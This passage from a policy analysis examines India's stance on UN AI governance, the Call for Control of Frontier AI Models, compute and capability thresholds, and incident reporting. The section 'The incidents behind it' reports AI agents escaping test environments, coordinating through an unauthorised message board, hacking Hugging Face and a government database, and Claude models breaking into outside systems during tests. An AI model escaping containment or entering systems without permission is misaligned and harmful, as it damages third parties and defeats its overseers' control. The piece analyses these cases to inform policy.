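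Pakistan and Zimbabwe urged governments in Geneva to take the fund forward. Singh did not mention it, but the speech was short, so the omission is weak evidence of reluctance. Since the financing options include computing credits, India could contribute some of its idle chip hours instead of cash.

Some of the existing help is hard to find or overlaps. UN officials in Geneva presented an online directory that lists 623 capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN bodies. Only 87 (14%) involve more than one body. Such a directory could save a small ministry a good deal of time when it looks for training.

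### What governments can agree in 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair it. Unlike the chairs of the first Dialogue, they must hold talks among governments to agree "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance.

These will feed into a review of the whole Compact during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027. At that review, governments may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. A common understanding will not be legally binding, but governments will find it harder to disown than a co-chairs' summary because they will have negotiated it.

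### The primacy of member states

In paragraph 15 of its priorities paper, the Permanent Mission of India promises to keep arguing for the "primacy of Member States" in building an AI framework. The alternative is to give companies, researchers and civic groups an equal role. ICANN, the American nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names, comes close to this. Governments advise ICANN but have no vote on its board.

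The Dialogue falls between the two. Everyone may speak, but only governments will negotiate the common understandings, and they need only take the other contributions into account. India therefore already has most of what it asks for at the UN. Singh praised the Dialogue for giving industry, academia and civil society "a meaningful voice", which is compatible with the primacy of governments as long as these groups don't get a vote.

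The best argument for the primacy of governments is that giving each type of participant an equal share of seats would leave countries unequally represented. Suppose a meeting has 100 seats, with 25 each for governments, companies, researchers and civic groups. Malawi might get one government seat. The United States would also get one, but American companies could easily fill ten more, and American universities and campaign groups another ten. Governments are also the only participants that can pass laws, and voters can remove at least some of them.

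Companies and researchers know things that governments do not. Strickland said in Geneva that industry, unlike government, understands the state and direction of AI development. That is a good reason to question companies closely, but a poor reason to let them vote on their own obligations. Regulators decide whether to approve drugs, even though drug companies know their products best.

Civic groups have a different claim to take part, because governments can cause harm with AI themselves. For example, an Indian diplomat is unlikely to raise the anti-Muslim video that the ruling party's Assam branch posted. If only governments set the agenda, such cases may never come up. Aneja and Gupta want a formal way for evidence from affected communities to influence the Dialogue's findings. They also point out that putting officials, executives and campaigners in the same meeting does not give them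 equal power.

Leaving the final decision to states seems right, since they will have to carry it out. But the argument for state primacy is little help in deciding who should speak, see drafts or submit evidence, and India's paper does not explain whether it wants other groups to have a smaller role than they have now.

### Whether a seat brings influence

Suppose Malawi wants AI companies to give foreign governments a year's notice before withdrawing a model, to prevent another sudden loss like that of Claude Fable 5 in June. Its ministry sends the UN a written proposal and, if it can afford the fare, a delegate to New York.

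A delegate will have only a few minutes to speak, since three-minute statements from 163 delegations would last more than eight hours. Most of the work happens in the negotiations around the meeting, where negotiators have to decide which models a rule covers and whether a supplier may cut off a customer that uses one for a cyberattack. A large foreign ministry can send a lawyer and an engineer, while Malawi's delegate may also be covering climate and trade.

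The Panel could assess what is known about such interruptions, so Malawi would not have to pay for its own study. But the Panel could not recommend the notice period, and companies would not have to show it their contracts.

If other governments liked the proposal, it might become a phrase about "reliable access" in the common understandings. The General Assembly could then adopt a resolution, but its resolutions on such matters are not binding. A treaty would bind only the countries that joined it, and one on reliable access would need the United States, whose government ordered the withdrawal in June and objects to any UN work on AI.

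The concentration of AI in two countries matters more than the number of seats. A majority of states could appoint the Panel over American objections because it needed only members and a small staff, but they cannot make anyone pay into a fund or keep an AI model available.

China is much friendlier to the UN bodies and has urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". But it also has its own World AI Cooperation Organization, and the United States has Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories after its June summit. Each power can set the terms in its own group, so countries may well make important deals over chips and models in these groups.

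A seat at the UN can still be useful if countries act on what they agree. If sixty governments put Malawi's notice clause into their contracts, a supplier that refused it would risk losing them all as customers. This would not require a treaty, but the clause could not override an order from the US government.

India has more ways to exert influence than most of the countries it speaks for. France included India as a partner at the G7 summit in June, where leaders had lunch with the heads of the main American AI companies. India also belongs to Pax Silica and has negotiated with Washington over access to Anthropic's security programme. "Back row" describes Malawi better than India. India could raise the notice clause in meetings that Malawi cannot attend, which would probably help Malawi more than another speech in the Assembly.

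## National choice and common rules for the most capable models

Jaishankar told the General Assembly that each nation has a right to shape its own AI. Five days earlier, the leaders of 20 other countries had asked for common rules on frontier models. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because few national AI projects would come near any of the limits under discussion. They are harder to reconcile for models that can do serious harm in countries whose governments have no say over how the developer builds or releases them.

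### The Call for Control

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) first listed 21 national leaders from 20 countries as signatories, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. The president of the European Commission also signed. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries, so either another country had joined or the count includes Finland twice. Eleven of the original 20 countries are European. The others include South Africa, Kenya, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. No country in Latin America or South Asia, including India, is on the list.

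The leaders want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. A company can't make a test mandatory for its rivals, so in practice governments would have to pass laws. The leaders also want qualified evaluators to have enough access to judge the risks. This access matters because an ordinary account shows only what the model's safeguards let through. Evaluators who can switch the safeguards off can learn what the model could do for someone who got around them.

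They want governments and regional organisations to agree on common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and "trusted evaluation", and call for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". At the Global South meeting, Jaishankar gave almost the same warning about new divides.

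Their most ambitious request is that UN member states build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Suppose the standard is that no model should be able to break into a well-defended hospital network without human help. If a developer reports that its new model can, the institution's experts check the result and governments meet to discuss it. The text gives the institution no power to stop the release, so what happens after the meeting would depend on the developer's home government.

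*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Wyckoff, 2025) argues against consolidating AI governance in this way. It contends that only a network of separate bodies can keep up with AI, and that reformers should open the bodies that write technical standards to poorer countries. A network is quicker to set up, but it can't inspect an unwilling company. A new institution could do so only if the company's home state had joined it.

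### The incidents behind it

AI had become a major topic at the Assembly after people lost control of AI systems and company insiders gave warnings, according to Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026). In the Call, the leaders refer to unnamed AI systems that got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real-world systems without permission.

The UN's Scientific Panel described one such case in a brief on AI agents published as the Assembly opened. According to the summary in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a swarm of agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI. On 23 September the Australian prime minister, who had signed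 the Call, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four similar cases, in which Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

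The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's four cases all happened during testing. A rule requiring tests before release would not have prevented them, and more testing gives agents more chances to escape. The Call's signatories would therefore need a standard for running dangerous tests safely, including rules on network isolation and who watches the agents. The evaluators they want to empower would also have to follow it.

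### The Security Council on 23 September

France, which held the Security Council's presidency, convened a ministerial meeting on frontier AI two days after the launch of the Call. The Center on International Cooperation calls it the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France argued that AI is a matter for the Council because it spreads expertise in computing, biology and chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses. India is not currently a member of the Council.

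Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, told the Council that no country can contain these risks alone. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Without a common definition, a company that reports every time an agent opens a file without permission will look far more dangerous than one that reports only damage, and companies will learn to report less.

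The heads of two leading AI companies also wanted cooperation. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for sharing newly found threats. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation and verification systems that let states assess frontier models. According to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), someone from Hugging Face also spoke, so the Council heard from both the company whose agents had escaped and the company they had attacked.

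The United States and China disagreed about who should make the rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The American position is a serious obstacle to any institution meant to inspect frontier developers, since most of the leading ones are American.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and developing countries to have more representation. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he hoped for a global framework with broad consensus soon, better emergency response and closer cross-border cooperation. He also invited more countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. On 31 July, Fu had made a similar case for the UN and for open-source cooperation (China Daily, 2026).

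Fu also said that every country has the right to choose its AI technologies, products and services according to its needs and the market. This is mainly a right to buy from anyone, including China. Jaishankar's remarks three days later sounded similar, but he talked about countries' "own models" and did not want them to be mere consumers. Fu criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides. Beijing would presumably count Pax Silica, the American-led group to which India belongs, as one of them.

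### The American and Chinese deal on incidents

Washington and Beijing can cooperate on AI despite this disagreement. The Center on International Cooperation counts "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents" among the week's main developments, alongside the UN's own work and coalitions like the one behind the Call.

A deal on incidents is valuable to Washington and Beijing because each could mistake the other's accident for an attack. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in California and breaks into the computers that run a Chinese port. Chinese investigators see intrusions from American addresses using methods like those of a state hacking team. If Washington calls within the hour, identifies the model and explains how to block it, the port can recover and the two militaries have less reason to prepare for conflict. Beijing still has to decide whether to believe the call, since a real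 attacker could offer the same excuse. Logs from the escaped agent would help, but the developer might be reluctant to give them to a Chinese ministry.

A bilateral deal does not by itself protect other countries. If the same agent got into a port near Mumbai, India would not learn of it quickly unless the deal provided for warnings to third countries or Washington chose to send one. The shared reporting in the Call would give India a much stronger claim to be told.

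The deal also suggests that the United States objects more to international bodies with authority over AI than to cooperation itself. If so, incident reporting is the part of the Call it could most easily accept.

### Malaysia, Germany, Belize and Singapore

Several governments complained in the General Debate that too few countries and companies control AI, but they wanted different remedies. According to IANS, the Malaysian foreign minister was mainly concerned about ownership. He said that a handful of private actors now influence how billions of people communicate, work, pay for things and get information. Common safety tests would do little about this, because even a perfectly safe foreign model can still leave Malaysia as a host for other countries' data centres.

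The German foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, said companies in two countries hold most of the world's AI patents. He concluded that "whenever power becomes global, responsibility must become global, too" and called for common safety requirements for the most capable models. Unlike Malaysia, which wants a share of the business, Germany wants to constrain how the leading companies use their power.

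Belize has about 400,000 people and little prospect of either. Its prime minister also feared that badly governed AI would deepen inequality, displace workers and expose critical systems. A state that small can't force a frontier developer to do anything, which is probably why he put little faith in national laws. Common rules would give Belize some protection it could not provide for itself.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called AI "the most urgent frontier" and asked for investment in science, infrastructure and skills, and for safeguards to keep people in control. Singapore and Germany signed the Call. Malaysia and Belize were not on the first list of signatories, though Belize's argument leads more directly to common rules than Singapore's does.

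### Farm advice and foreign networks

Suppose a public laboratory in Karnataka builds a Kannada model to advise farmers on when to sow and how much fertiliser to use. If the advice is to use twice the right amount, farmers in Karnataka lose money, but they can complain to officials who can correct or withdraw the model, so outsiders have little reason to interfere. If the laboratory makes a Bengali version and farmers in Bangladesh start using it, their government can test or block it like any other foreign product.

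Suppose a company in Bengaluru publishes a model that can break into hospital networks, and a criminal in a third country uses it against a hospital in Nairobi. The Kenyan government could not have kept the model out, because the attacker doesn't need Kenya's permission to use it. India's right to shape its AI has in effect reduced Kenya's control over its own hospitals. Jaishankar gave that right to "each nation", so it can hardly include the freedom to expose other nations to attack.

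International law already limits sovereignty in this way. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. Lawyers disagree about how far this duty extends to cyber operations, and publishing a model that somebody else misuses contributes less directly to an attack than hosting the attacker does. The duty also covers only what a state knowingly allows. A government that has never had the Bengaluru model tested can truthfully say that it didn't know, so it has a reason not to test unless the law requires it.

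Many real models are somewhere between these two. A model that is good at finding and fixing bugs in software will usually be good at finding bugs to exploit, so an Indian company could build a dangerous model while trying to build a programming assistant. A ministry might also deliberately train a hacking model for defence. The Call's demand for testing is addressed to companies, and the UN's two AI bodies cover only civilian uses, so a state's own hacking model might not be covered by either.

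### Which rules would restrict whom

Regulators can decide which models to cover by measuring the compute used in training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a threshold of around 10^26 operations for reporting and independent testing, the same figure as in China's draft export controls. That is almost 140 times the compute used to train Sarvam's 105B model, which took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations by the formula used earlier. If the company's planned trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters for each token and trained on 30 trillion tokens, it would take 9 × 10^24 operations, or 9% of the threshold.

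A compute threshold therefore exempts Indian developers and most other national projects, but it also misses some dangerous models. In the earlier example, adapting a 70-billion-parameter model took 8.4 × 10^21 operations, about 1/12,000 of the threshold. A company could use that much compute to make a strong open-weight model much better at hacking. A regulator could also count the compute used for the original training, but efficient developers might still stay below the threshold. DeepSeek's V3, for example, took 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, about 1/30 of the threshold.

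A capability threshold depends on what the model can do. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists capabilities that experts associate with loss of control, including offensive hacking, scheming, autonomous replication and the ability to develop AI. It also notes that experts disagree about how likely or near loss of control is. A threshold for hacking is easier to agree on than one for scheming, because testers can build a practice network and see whether the model gets in. The drawback of capability thresholds is that somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rule covers it.

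Testing every model thoroughly would take too many people. If developers release 500 notable models a year and a full evaluation takes 20 person-weeks, the evaluations would take 10,000 person-weeks, or a year's work for about 220 specialists. If a quick automated check narrows the list to the 20 most worrying models, nine specialists can do the full evaluations. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why it makes sense to check the Kannada model for an hour and then leave it alone.

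| Rule | Farm-advice model | Adapted open-weight model that can hack | New frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold of 10^26 operations | Exempt | Probably exempt | Covered |
| Capability threshold for hacking | Exempt after a quick check | Covered | Covered |
| Full independent testing above the capability threshold | Not needed | Needed before publication | Needed before release |
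| Reports of serious incidents | Rarely relevant | Hard to trace once people have downloaded it | Mostly the developer's job |
| Limits on release | None | No public download | Approved users first |

Requiring incident reports doesn't restrict anyone's choice of model, so it is the easiest rule to reconcile with Jaishankar's position. It works best for models that run on the developer's own machines, because the developer can read the logs. A developer that has published a model's parameters may never find out how people use the model.

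Of the possible common rules, limits on release would hurt developing countries most. Open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability by only six to seven months, so restricting closed models delays attackers by about half a year. To delay them longer, governments would also have to restrict open-weight models. But a ministry in Malawi or a company like Sarvam depends on downloading those models much more than a rich country does. A strict rule would send such users back to renting access from American companies, and the US government can cut off that access. India has already worried about being cut off. Seth (2026) reported in June, in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*, that, according to the Indian government, the US had promised India continued access to AI after the restrictions on Anthropic's models.

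Six months is still useful if defenders spend it repairing their systems, which they can do much better with early access to the restricted model. Countries outside the arrangement would accept the limit but get little of the benefit. A fair release rule would therefore give hospitals and ports in every participating country access to the model, or at least the list of flaws to fix.

### The fear of locking in today's leaders

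Developing countries have good reason to suspect that safety rules will protect the leading companies. An evaluation costs about the same whoever built the model. A $1 million evaluation would add about 0.1% to the estimated $694 million cost of Grok 4's training compute, but it would more than double the $840,000 that the compute for Sarvam's two models would cost at unsubsidised rates. Leading companies also have the staff to sit on standards committees. Altman has asked for common ways to measure capabilities, and OpenAI is likely to have a large part in designing them.

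India has objected to this kind of arrangement before. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers only the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967, and India has always refused to join because it considers the treaty discriminatory. "NPT for AI" is therefore a poor name for a proposal made to India.

The comparison fits a rule that would let existing frontier developers carry on while stopping newcomers from training models as large, because that would repeat what India dislikes about the treaty. It fits a duty to test every model above a capability threshold much less well. That duty would fall first on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their Chinese rivals, and would apply to an Indian company only if it caught up. The cost objection is also weaker above the threshold. A developer that can afford to train such a model can afford $1 million for testing,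 and governments could pay for testing at smaller firms whose models fail the quick check.

The reply to the fear of lock-in is that countries without evaluators already bear risks they can't assess. Kenya has no frontier developer, but its hospitals are connected to the same internet as everyone else's. Without outside help, its government has to rely on the developer's claims about a model.

Even rich countries lack this expertise. On 12 November Norway and Britain signed a non-binding statement under which Norway will seek closer cooperation with the British AI Security Institute on testing models (Xinhua, *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation*, 2026). The statement also covers compute, defence and international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If Norway, which launched the Call, needs outside help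 with testing, most developing countries need it even more.

A government that relies on another country's evaluator has to trust it. Norway and Britain are NATO allies, but a government in Nairobi or New Delhi may feel less sure that a British institute would share bad news about an American model. Twenty governments could instead set up their own joint evaluator. Employing thirty specialists at $150,000 each would cost $4.5 million a year, or $225,000 per government. That is affordable, but the evaluator would also need access to the models. It could download open-weight models and pay to use closed ones, but it could not examine a model still inside a laboratory, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, unless the company or its government agreed.

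The best argument for India to support common rules is that it has little power on its own to make an American developer accept independent testing. A group of countries with several hundred million AI users between them could make such testing a condition of sale, although each would have to be willing to go without a model whose developer refused.

A government can want both sovereignty and common rules. Nordic and Baltic ministers adopted a joint statement in November on digital sovereignty and the region's overreliance on a few providers. Norway announced at the same meeting in Copenhagen that frontier AI safety would be its main priority when it chairs the group's digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). South Africa's president signed the Call nine days after asking BRICS to invest in sovereign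 AI. None of these texts is binding, so these governments have not yet had to choose between the two aims.

### India's absence from the Call

It is unclear whether India has joined the Call since 21 September or explained its absence from the first list. That absence is poor evidence that it refused to join. France and Britain were missing too, yet France convened the Security Council two days later and Britain agreed in November to work with Norway on testing. The Call remains open to leaders of other countries.

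India has accepted much of the reasoning behind the Call before. According to the UK government, India endorsed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which governments agreed that frontier AI could pose substantial risks through deliberate misuse or unintended problems of control. In 2024 it also signed a statement in Seoul on how to assess those risks. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* reports that the possible criteria included a model's capabilities, safeguards and foreseeable misuse. Neither text committed India to mandatory testing or a new institution, the parts of the Call that go furthest beyond India's voluntary approach.

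Fear of annoying Washington is a possible but not very convincing explanation. On 15 November India and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, an American-led text on protecting the technology and supply chains behind AI. IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026) lists among the signatories Australia, Singapore and the Emirates, which had all signed the Call. One of the five proposed areas of joint work is AI security and resilience, so India may discuss some of the same risks there. No African or Latin American country signed, which fits poorly with Jaishankar's wish that AI governance should not sideline the Global South.

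### The Paris Call and Guterres's deadline

Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Teige (2026) reports in *Finland's AI Safety Push* that Finland joined the pledge, under which signatories are to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities and warn one another when something serious goes wrong.

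The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Prime Minister of Canada, calls for advanced AI to be safe and "widely available to all", a phrase India could easily endorse. But its signatories promise outside testing only "where appropriate", so a company that has signed can still decide that outside testing of its next model isn't appropriate. The leaders behind the Call for Control had asked for such testing to be mandatory. The declaration also sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The Paris Call has weaker terms, but unlike the September Call for Control, it has been signed by developers of frontier models.

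On 23 November Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that he wanted common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and "credible and independent oversight". He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, whose makers, he said, had earned public trust because governments held them to account.

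It is also unclear how India responded to the Paris Call and to Guterres's deadline. On 24 November, Guterres repeated his call for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, but Indian diplomats have called such a treaty premature. They have more in common with him on the choice of forum, since he wants to work through the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel.

The deadline is November 2027, nearly eleven months after Guterres leaves office. Governments will try to agree on common understandings at the Dialogue in New York in May. That meeting gives India an early chance to say which limits on frontier models, if any, it would accept for its own developers.
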